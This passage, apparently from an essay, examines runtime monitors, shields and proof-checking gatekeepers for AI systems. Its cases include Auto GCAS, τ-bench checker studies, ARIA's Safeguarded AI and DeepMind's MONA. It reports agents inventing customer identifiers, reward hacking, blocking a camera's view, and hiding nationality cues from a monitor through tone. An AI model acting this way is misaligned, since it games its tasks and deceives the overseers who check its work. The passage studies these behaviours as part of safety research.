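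The first term is how fast the margin would change if *u* were zero, and the second is the change due to the command. At each moment, a program picks the command closest to the one requested among those that satisfy the inequality.

For the car, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, or *h* = *d* − *v*²/10. Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *a*/5), where *a* is the acceleration. If α(*h*) is simply *h* (per second), the inequality reduces to

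*a* ≤ 5(*h*/*v* − 1).

At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 72 m | 32 m | 3 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (brake gently) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (brake fully) |

Full braking satisfies the inequality whenever the margin is not negative, so the program always has at least one permitted command. The calculation assumes that the program adjusts its commands continuously, so a program that acts only every half second needs some extra distance. In simulations of a similar problem, Hobbs and colleagues found that barrier methods intervened more smoothly than switching but kept the machine slightly further from the safety limit. For more complicated machines, the main difficulty is finding a suitable *h*.

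### Shielding a learned policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The rule it learns for choosing actions, called its *policy*, may be a neural network that nobody can understand. Engineers can subtract reward for dangerous actions, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee safety once the policy is in use, and that the right penalty is hard to set. A *shield* instead filters the actions that the policy chooses.

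Let Next(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that the world model allows after action *a* in state *s*. The shield allows an action only if

every state in Next(*s*, *a*) is in S,

and replaces any other action with an allowed one. If every state in S has at least one allowed action, a system that starts in S never leaves it, for the same reason that the travel agent's accepted actions never break the contract.

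Suppose a learned policy runs the reservoir. The level must stay between 20 and 100, and 5 to 15 units flow in each day. From level *L*, a release of *r* units leads to a level between *L* + 5 − *r* and *L* + 15 − *r*, so the shield allows only releases between *L* − 85 and *L* − 15. If the level is 30 and the policy selects a release of 25 units because electricity is expensive that day, the shield cuts the release to 15.

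The gates also have to be able to do what the shield requires. If they could release at most 10 units a day, an inflow of 15 every day would eventually overfill the reservoir from any starting level, so the safe set would be empty and no shield could work. Calculating the safe set reveals this before anyone gives the policy control of the gates.

Engineers can also use a shield during training, when a learning robot might otherwise damage itself or hurt someone. Hobbs and colleagues consider how best to do this an open question.

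### Pulling an F-16 away from the ground

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed their attention on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The pilot is the untrusted controller in the case of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014.

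Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at that moment. It compares this path with a map of the terrain, plus a buffer. When the path meets the terrain or the buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reported this as the system's fourth confirmed save.

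The total has since grown, though the developers' published counts differ slightly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots and can prevent 98 percent of these accidents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the trade magazine Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

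These counts leave out the problems caused by unnecessary interventions. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. The system stays off during landings and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

To decide what counted as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much time remained before even an immediate recovery would have scraped the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system activates with less time than that remaining, the activation is not a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This criterion does not give the rate of nuisance activations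 in service.

One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Other research that Hobbs and colleagues summarise found that pilots trusted it partly because they could turn it off, and that test pilots trusted it more once they knew it was 98 percent reliable. Pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre, which was familiar from training and close to what they would have done themselves, so they could understand the backup without following the calculations that triggered it. That familiarity mattered because the system protects pilots only while they leave it on.

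### An optimised table of advice

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems for civil aircraft that choose their advice from a large table computed by optimisation. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of uncertain movements. They assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and smaller penalties to alerts and changes of advice, then worked backwards from the end of the encounter to calculate the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation. During a flight, the system looks up the situation in the table and gives the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

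Optimising an expected cost does not guarantee a good result in every case. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and their colleagues proved conditions under which an instruction such as "climb" keeps two aircraft apart, if the pilot follows it and the other aircraft behaves as modelled. They compared these conditions with a development version of the table, found situations in which its advice conflicted with them, and reported these to the developers. Regulators accepted the system on largely statistical evidence, from simulated encounters based on recorded air traffic and from flight tests, without a proof that every entry in the table is safe.

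### Blocking the actions of language-model agents

AI agents built on language models book flights, change orders and run household robots. Developers increasingly place a monitor between such an agent and its tools. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in these agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach to enforcement, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

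ProbGuard, one system in the review, uses records of past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when the risk is too high. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent, and the agents still completed 80.4 percent of their tasks. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, so ProbGuard lowers the risk but does not provide the kind of guarantee that applies to the braking car. Its estimates also depend on future runs resembling past ones.

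Much of the review's discussion concerns a less encouraging result that Sah, Sah and colleagues reported in *The Verifier Tax* (2026). They tested two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents must follow written procedures, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. Across 2,970 runs, they compared agents that acted directly with agents that had to submit each proposed action to a checker first. In one version, the checker had the full list of rules. If the checker rejected an action, the agent could revise it.

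In the shop tasks, the checker stopped 94.1 percent of the rule-breaking actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed, but hardly any tasks were completed correctly and without a violation.

| Model and tasks | Completed safely: no checker | Completed safely: with rules checker | Completed with a violation: no checker | Completed with a violation: with rules checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
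| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Dantas and colleagues show that blocking most bad actions was not enough to make their agents complete tasks safely. They list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely, but their table does not support that wording. Safe completion was just as rare without the checker, and in three of the four settings it was slightly more common with it.

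One reason is that the 94.1 percent rate is measured per proposed action, while a single violation makes the whole task unsafe. If an agent proposed ten forbidden actions and the checker had an independent 94.1 percent chance of catching each one, at least one would get through 46 percent of the time.

Another reason is that the agents made up information. In one shop task, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted this, and the benchmark recorded a success. Invented identifiers like these appeared in 93.7 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's shop runs. Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents invent identifiers to get round a block, but the agent in this example had no checker. Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. A language-model checker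 that reads only text has difficulty tracing where an identifier came from.

This checker also differed from a Simplex monitor in important ways. It was the same language model as the agent, so the two could share weaknesses. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and Sah and colleagues calculated that ending those runs instead would have changed the results very little. The lack of a trusted backup mattered more, because after a rejection the same agent had to find a safe way to continue, and it rarely could. In one run where the agent succeeded, the checker stopped a flight change, and the agent apologised, confirmed the customer's identity and completed the task. The checked agents also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the unchecked ones.

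A monitor that supplies an alternative may do better. Agent-C, another system in the review, steers a language model as it writes a tool call so that the call follows the rules. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and task performance from 66.1 to 70.6 percent.

All of these figures are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for seven of nine main claims "Very Low", the lowest rating, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The claim from Sah and colleagues is among the seven because it rests on one study of one kind of task. When three of the reviewers repeated the review's search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the original search had missed. Both models in the τ-bench study are also small and far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, which might recover from a rejection much more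 often.

### Good and bad decisions inside the limits

If a sound monitor and backup are in place, and the world model and sensors are right, people can let a controller they do not understand run a machine and know that it will stay within its limits. The proof holds whether the controller is brilliant, broken or hostile, so people cannot use it to tell which kind they have. They also cannot use it to tell whether the controller is doing its task correctly, such as whether a car that keeps a safe distance from every obstacle is driving to the right city.

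One of Sha's examples is a pump that lets a patient recovering from surgery press a button for more morphine. The patient may press it at the wrong time or for the wrong reason, and nobody can verify a patient the way they would verify a program. A limit on the total dose can still prevent a lethal overdose, but it does not show whether the patient needs morphine or whether the pain is a sign of something a doctor should look at. The pump responds only near the limit, so it does not catch poor decisions well below it.

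Sometimes a machine cannot stay within all its limits at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a *geofence*, the boundary of the area where it may fly. One experimental system deals with the most serious danger first, so it pulls up and may cross the boundary. Most people would approve of that order, but the engineers had to choose it, because they could not have derived it from a proof about either limit.

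The backup may also leave the job unfinished. A car that has stopped 10 m from a fallen tree is safe, but someone still has to decide how its passengers will get home. In aviation, that person is usually a pilot. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) explain that current safety assurance relies on automation handing control to a human when something goes wrong. They warn that the pilot and the automation may by then understand the aircraft's state differently. The pilot then has to work out what is happening before doing anything useful, and knowing that the aircraft was within its limits a moment ago helps only a little.

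## The case that a verified guarantee is enough

In aviation, a pilot can take over when automation fails. Some researchers expect AI systems to produce plans that nobody could follow well enough to take over. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee that people stay in control of such systems. Under their proposal, an AI system that people don't understand could still recommend actions, but it would have to supply a safety proof with each one, and secure hardware would check the proof before the action was taken. In 2024 they joined Dalrymple and colleagues in describing a wider family of methods, *guaranteed safe AI*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has since put £59 million into developing the idea, according to its programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*.

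### Reasons to rely on a proof

Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it. Suppose an AI system's goal is to flood the valley below the reservoir. It can search for a proof that its releases keep the level below 100 units, but if the model allows the level to go higher, no valid proof exists, however intelligent the system is. The operators therefore don't need to know the system's goal. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this important because a system may learn goals that its developers never intended, and they see no convincing way yet to prevent this.

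Tests offer little protection against such a system, since it could behave well whenever it recognised a test. Even with an honest system, testers can try only a tiny share of the possible cases. A controller that reads forty gauges, each with a hundred possible values, has 10⁸⁰ possible inputs, but a proof can cover them all. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the ARIA programme's original plan, adds that people build AI models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates more untested situations.

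Covering every case also helps during training. An AI system rewarded for passing tests may learn to write code that passes them but fails in other cases, a problem known as *reward hacking*. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a trusted proof checker is much harder to cheat than tests because the system must prove its code correct in every case.

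Proofs also work for plans that nobody could read. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes AI-written programs and proofs that are too long to read, though 300 lines of Python are enough to check the proofs. If the operators move from three releases at one dam to ten thousand gate settings across forty dams, they can still use the same checker, while anyone who wanted to understand the new plan would have far more to learn.

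An AI system that could persuade a person to accept a bad plan could not persuade a proof checker to accept a bad proof. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) contrasts "persuading some judge" with making harm impossible under the laws of physics. A proof can meet that very high standard only if its world model is right.

Critics object that the world may be too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that their method requires people to write them down. An operator who approves the release plan on instinct also assumes something about tomorrow's rain, but nobody can inspect that assumption. When the inflow range of 5 to 15 units is written down, a hydrologist can dispute it, a regulator can demand a wider one, and a gauge can trigger an alarm on the first day that inflow falls outside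 it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks other methods avoid the problem, but writing an assumption down doesn't make it true.

### Three parts, graded by level

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, and grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. They grade world models from level 0 to level 5.

| Level | World model | What this could mean for the reservoir |
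|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | A controller that learned from past releases |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts tomorrow's level |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models made by experts | A program that proposes rainfall models, which hydrologists compare with published ones |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A rainfall model that hydrologists have checked in full |
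| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics | A model of flow through the gates, derived from physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the software never orders a release above 30 units, whatever happens outside |

One system can combine several levels. The reservoir's engineers might derive the behaviour of the gates from physics but use a weaker model for the farmers who draw water.

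Specifications range from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7. At level 1 people judge the system's safety themselves, and at level 2 a black-box AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. The reservoir's limits of 20 and 100 belong to level 3, which covers hand-written rules for properties that are fairly easy to formalise. A rule against large releases while someone is on the footpath could be level 4, with the rule written in logic and a neural network judging from camera images whether anyone is there. Level 5 combines parts that AI writes and people audit, and level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand. Level 7 would express everything people might want in every context, so it is the only level certain to include the footpath.

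Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels, with tests near the bottom and automated searches for failures in the middle. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, which limits what share of the possible cases could remain unexamined. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof makes that bound zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. In a footnote, they explain that level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people need to understand only the verifier's few hundred lines of code, not the system or the proof.

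### What people still have to understand

That footnote covers the checking but not the world model and specification the checker uses. Dalrymple and colleagues say elsewhere that the AI system may remain uninterpretable, but that people should ideally be able to understand the world model. Dalrymple is firmer in the ARIA plan, which lets black-box AI search for proofs but requires teams of people to audit the models. Tegmark and Omohundro also want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them make it complete.

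So supporters of this position do require understanding of the model and specification, but not of the plan's rationale. This is a real concession, because it rules out accepting a proof about a model that nobody has understood.

The model is often easier to understand than the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The reservoir model likewise uses one rule to calculate the next day's level, however many releases the operators consider. Once experts have audited that rule, they can use it to check thousands of plans, and people outside the company can audit it too.

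But chess is an unusually favourable example. People invented its rules, so a complete and correct list exists. Hydrologists have to discover how a river behaves. A model of forty dams, their weather and the farms around them might be as hard to follow as any plan. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether the model is simpler than the plan is an empirical question in each domain. They also concede that people may have to choose between an accurate model of human behaviour and one they can understand.

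They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate enough world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form no person could audit.

Their own historical example also supports using models that people understand. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, before better engineering theory cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. Engineers could use that theory to question a design as well as to calculate its strength.

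People who audit the model instead of the plan can miss problems that the plan would bring to mind. The operator thought of the footpath when she saw "day two: 25" in the plan, and the limits of 20 and 100 would not have reminded her of it. Reviewers could catch some of these problems by looking at examples of what a verified system would do, which Dalrymple includes in the ARIA plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also calls for tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. People would then still read some plans, to find faults in the specification.

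Both versions of the plan expect AI to help write the models and specifications, so the AI's motives matter again. A checker can catch an invalid proof from a hostile planner, but not an inflow range that a hostile assistant has made slightly too narrow. Ammann says AI should be able to help without anyone trusting it blindly, but that how much it can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

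The concession makes the position more exact and harder to satisfy. People do not need to understand the plan if they understand the model and specification well enough to notice what a careless or hostile author has put into them. If they cannot notice this, even a valid proof gives them much less reason to accept the plan.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's programme began as an attempt to demonstrate this outside the laboratory. Dalrymple proposed a *gatekeeper* that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits, with a backup policy for when verification failed. Possible uses included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials. The larger aim was to convince governments and AI companies that powerful AI could do valuable work for them even if they ran it only behind such gatekeepers.

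In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's planned machine-learning project. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports that the £18 million set aside for the project went to software tools for modelling and proof. In an interview about the decision, ARIA quotes Dalrymple, now the programme's technical adviser, as saying that AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated project. ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

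As of December 2026, ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from systems for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. In its call for proposals, ARIA also invited teams to attack security-critical systems, which can reveal assumptions that the proofs left out.

There is already some evidence that proofs work well in this field. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real systems, one of them a piloted helicopter. Historically, the effort of proving such systems correct has grown too fast with their size, and the AI tools are meant to change this.

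ARIA turned to cybersecurity before the programme had shown whether gatekeepers would work in a power grid or a supply chain, not because they had failed there. Software is also easier to guarantee. A computer follows its instructions much more closely than a river follows a hydrologist's model, and Tegmark and Omohundro consider it easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be only weak evidence that a guarantee is enough for running a dam. Ammann intends to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, and a few earlier projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, are continuing to their scheduled end.

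### Acceptable plans without proofs

A gatekeeper rejects any plan that lacks a valid proof, even a good plan. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains.

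*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the objection. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a plan is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A plan to release 10 units every day for a century has low complexity, while a century of releases chosen by tossing coins almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the list could print it.

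Hasan proves that for any sound checker and any large enough number *n*, nobody can prove a statement of the form

this plan obeys the constraints, and its complexity is greater than *n*.

Suppose someone could prove such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. A program could then search all possible proofs for a proof of such a statement and print the plan. Apart from the number one million, which takes 20 binary digits to write, the program's instructions are the same for every *n*. If the whole program were 10,000 bits long, it would print a plan that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the proof cannot exist.

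Hasan concludes from this that no fixed checker can certify every acceptable plan above a given complexity, but that doesn't follow. The theorem is about proving that a plan is both acceptable and complex, and the obstacle is proving that it is complex, which the operators never need to do. Suppose an agent makes a million payments and tosses a coin each time to choose between one euro and two. The list of payments almost certainly has very high complexity, but a checker can add them up and confirm that the total is within a budget of two million euros. If a program can test a constraint in a finite time, the record of a successful test proves that the constraint is met. Hasan in fact recommends attaching a certificate to each output, which is what a gatekeeper requires.

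If controllers can run indefinitely and carry out any computation, then for any sound checker, some acceptable controllers have no proof. This limit has the same cause as the limit on checking PDDL+ plans, which is that no general method can tell which programs stop. A controller could be built to break a constraint if and only if some other program stops. If every controller that never breaks its constraints had a proof of this, one could run the controller while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually either a violation or a proof would appear and show whether the other program stops, which no method can do for every program.

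This result shows that an unprovable system need not have a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro come close to assuming the opposite when they write that, without a proof of safety, hostile AI systems will very likely find vulnerabilities to exploit. In practice the limit may matter little, because an AI system can look for a plan that is both good and provable. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend creating a program and its proof together, which makes a good program less likely to turn out to be unprovable.

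More often, a proof may exist but be too hard to find. Tegmark reported in late 2025 that AI systems had produced verified programs for 82 percent of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. The tasks they failed may still have correct solutions, and Tegmark expected the figures to improve quickly.

A cautious world model can also make good plans impossible to verify. Suppose the reservoir's operators widen the daily inflow range from 5–15 units to 5–60 to prepare for a storm. Starting from 60 units, they need to release at least 80 over two days to stay below 100 if both days are stormy, but no more than 50 to stay above 20 if both are dry. No fixed two-day plan can meet both requirements, so the checker must reject them all, including those that would work in the weather that actually arrives.

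Approving one day at a time solves this problem. From level *L*, any release between *L* − 40 and *L* − 15 keeps the next day's level within both limits, so a plan exists every day if the gates can release enough. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving AI systems for limited periods, which leaves less to prove each time. But this works only for decisions that people can revisit the next day, so it would not work for building a dam.

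### When refusal is costly

A natural reply is that rejecting a good plan is safer than accepting a bad one. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss deliberately conservative specifications, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. Such a specification makes sense for a machine that synthesises DNA to order, because wrongly refusing a sequence may delay an experiment, but wrongly accepting one could help someone start an epidemic.

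The reply assumes that refusing leaves people in an acceptable position. Suppose a reservoir holds 60 units and a storm is about to bring 60 more. If the checker rejects every release plan and the operators keep the gates shut, the level will reach 120. Keeping them shut is also a plan, and it would fail the same check. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trusted backup in such cases. If no backup passes the check either, the operators have to choose between unproved options, and the lack of a proof is no reason to prefer shut gates.

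They might then compare expected costs. Suppose keeping the gates shut will certainly cause 20 million euros of damage, while an unproved release plan has a 95 percent chance of preventing all damage and a 5 percent chance of causing 100 million euros of damage. The plan's expected cost is 5 million euros, so refusing it is the worse choice. Refusal would be cheaper only if a failure cost more than 400 million. The argument for refusing is strongest when a failure could be catastrophic and waiting costs little. But the operators need a reason to believe the 95 percent figure, and without a proof that reason would have to come from tests, experience or an understanding of the plan.

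A specification can also leave out the harm that results from refusing to act. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Under this rule, a controller that keeps the gates shut during a flood counts as harmless, because doing nothing would have had the same result. Engineers can add a requirement that the controller prevent floods, but then every plan needs a proof of that too, and more good plans will be rejected.

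People may also respond to a rejection by using a system that has no gatekeeper. Dalrymple acknowledges that a system's safety doesn't matter unless people accept it as a substitute for less safe ones. His plan suggested that powerful states and companies might agree to use only guaranteed systems if the dangerous period lasted less than 15 years and those systems delivered more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI. At that minimum, they would give up almost 95 percent of the value during that period. In May 2026 Ammann judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so a plan that one organisation's gatekeeper rejects may go ahead elsewhere unchecked.

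## The case that people must understand the plan

Supporters of verified guarantees ask people to understand the world model and the specification. Their opponents think someone should also understand the plan, to notice problems the proof doesn't cover and to give reasons to the people the plan affects.

### What a rationale can reveal

Suppose an AI system schedules a hospital's operations for the coming month. A checker confirms that every patient has surgery before a medical deadline and that no surgeon, operating theatre or intensive-care bed is double-booked. The schedule puts four long operations on the same Friday. A nurse asks why, and learns that all four patients need a specialist anaesthetist who visits only on Fridays. She knows that this anaesthetist's patients tend to lose a lot of blood. She also knows that the hospital's weekly blood delivery comes on Saturday, so by Friday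 there may not be enough blood for all four operations.

The proof does not help because nobody wrote a constraint about blood. The reservoir operator thought of the footpath just by reading a release figure, but the nurse needed to know the reason for the dates, which probably would not have alerted her on their own.

Knowing the reason for a plan also helps people adjust it when circumstances change, as the reservoir's operators might need to if a storm were no longer forecast. If the anaesthetist falls ill, hospital staff who know the reason for the schedule can tell which operations to postpone and which patients could take the empty places.

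A supporter of guarantees can answer that a fast planner does this better. Staff enter the anaesthetist's new dates and a minute later have a new schedule with a new proof. A program can also monitor the proof's assumptions and raise an alarm when one of them changes. These are good answers for anything in the world model, but this model doesn't include blood. Understanding the plan helps most clearly with harms that nobody listed. But the nurse found the problem with blood only because she also knew about the deliveries, and only experiments can show how often people catch unlisted harms.

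### Why people believe a proof

Mathematicians rarely write proofs that a machine could check, yet they come to trust one another's theorems. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that this trust comes from what people do with a proof. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, who may lose interest or spot a mistake. If the proof survives, it goes through drafts, refereeing and publication. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, extend it and use it in other proofs. Any of these uses could expose an error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it.

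Proofs that consist mostly of calculation are harder to correct in this way. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group who reached contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third group confirmed the American result.

De Millo and colleagues expected program verification to fare even worse. A proof that a program meets its specification is long and shallow, so nobody would discuss it, borrow its ideas or even read it. In their example, a programmer submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer knows the code matches its specification, but not how it will behave outside the conditions the specification covers.

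They also warned that a proof can make a system more fragile, because people remove safety margins they built in when they were less sure. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected programmers to verify everything. A hospital manager might likewise stop keeping a spare theatre slot because the verified schedule never needs it. Staff would then have nowhere to move an operation when the blood ran short.

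Part of this attack is now outdated. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no checker would ever accept a real program, but researchers have since verified systems as complex as the seL4 kernel. People also don't have to read 20,000 lines of proof, because they can read and discuss the short checker instead, and everyone who uses the checker also tests it. According to a later comment on *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, the three had made excellent observations but had argued against a view held only by verification's most naive supporters.

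Their objections about specifications are stronger. A requirement starts as something people want, and no formal rule governs how they turn it into a formal specification. A check is also informative only if people derive the specification and the program independently of each other. If the planner finds no schedule in which every patient has surgery within six weeks, and staff respond by raising the limit to eight, the next check may well succeed, but it will provide no evidence that eight weeks is safe. The same problem arises when an AI system helps write the specification for its own plans.

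### Plans that run only once

Discussion and use take time, and some plans run only once. One argument in AI safety research considers the case of an AI system about to carry out a plan that will change the world. According to this argument, people could be even 50 percent confident that the plan will go well if they could review it and see that it works, if they understood the system's thinking well enough to know what outcomes it was aiming for, or if they had watched the system succeed at many similar tasks.

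None of these looks promising. A plan might consist of instructions for making DNA strands that supposedly build a protein factory, and reviewers could hardly confirm that the strands do only that. It might also leave most of its steps open, for instance by having the system run experiments and decide what to build from the results. Approving such a plan means trusting decisions the system will make later. Developers know little about these systems' reasoning, because they train it rather than design it. A good record on safe tasks may not carry over either, since a capable system could distinguish tests from real use.

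The proof behind a verified guarantee can cover every branch of a plan, including those that depend on experiments, but it would require a world model accurate enough to predict what the proteins do.

The argument is just as much a problem for people who insist on understanding a powerful system's plan. It supports their wish to understand the plan but gives equally good reason to doubt that anyone could. If they keep to their requirement, they have to refuse plans they can't understand or find a way to make AI systems propose plans that people can follow.

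### Training an AI system to take foreseeable steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have tested one way of doing this, called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA). It is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which a reinforcement learning agent learns a series of steps that earns a high reward but that its developers would not want. Each step may look harmless by itself.

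Ordinary training gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. In state *s*, the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected value of (γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …),

where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. If an early step makes it easier to cheat later, training strengthens that step, whether or not anyone understands the connection.

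Under MONA, the agent instead maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but training encourages only preparations whose value the overseer can foresee.

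Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments.

| Environment | Task | Cheating that ordinary training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a programming problem, then code that passes them | Correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass |
| Loan application | Rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text | Hints about nationality in the tone of the rewritten text |
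| Camera dropbox | Push one block into a hole on a grid while a camera watches | Blocking the camera's view, then pushing in two blocks |

In the camera task, ordinary training rewards cheating. The agent earns 1 point for each block it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step, and the task ends when the camera sees a block enter the hole. Suppose the agent can push in one block honestly in 10 steps, or obstruct the camera and push in two in 25 steps. The honest strategy earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, while cheating earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Under MONA, an agent that moves a block in front of the camera loses 0.01 for the step and gains little approval, because the overseer sees no use in the move. In the experiment, the agent trained with MONA did not learn to obstruct the camera.

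The other two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In the programming task, the agents earned a reward for writing correct tests, but not for writing tests that covered the problem well. The agent with ordinary training scored higher on its own tests, but the MONA agent's code did better on good tests that the researchers had withheld.

The loan task bears directly on what people can learn from a written explanation. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor read the rewritten application and penalised any mention of nationality. It almost never found one, yet the agent with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that agent's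 performance fell sharply. The MONA agent's performance did not fall sharply, and it scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

In one example, the loan applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary described a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was Welsh, but an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration when she was English. A loan officer who read either summary would have thought it gave the reasons for the decision.

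MONA stops working if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model finish the task and used its score as the approval. The agent soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that model through the tone of the summary.

### What foreseeable steps cost

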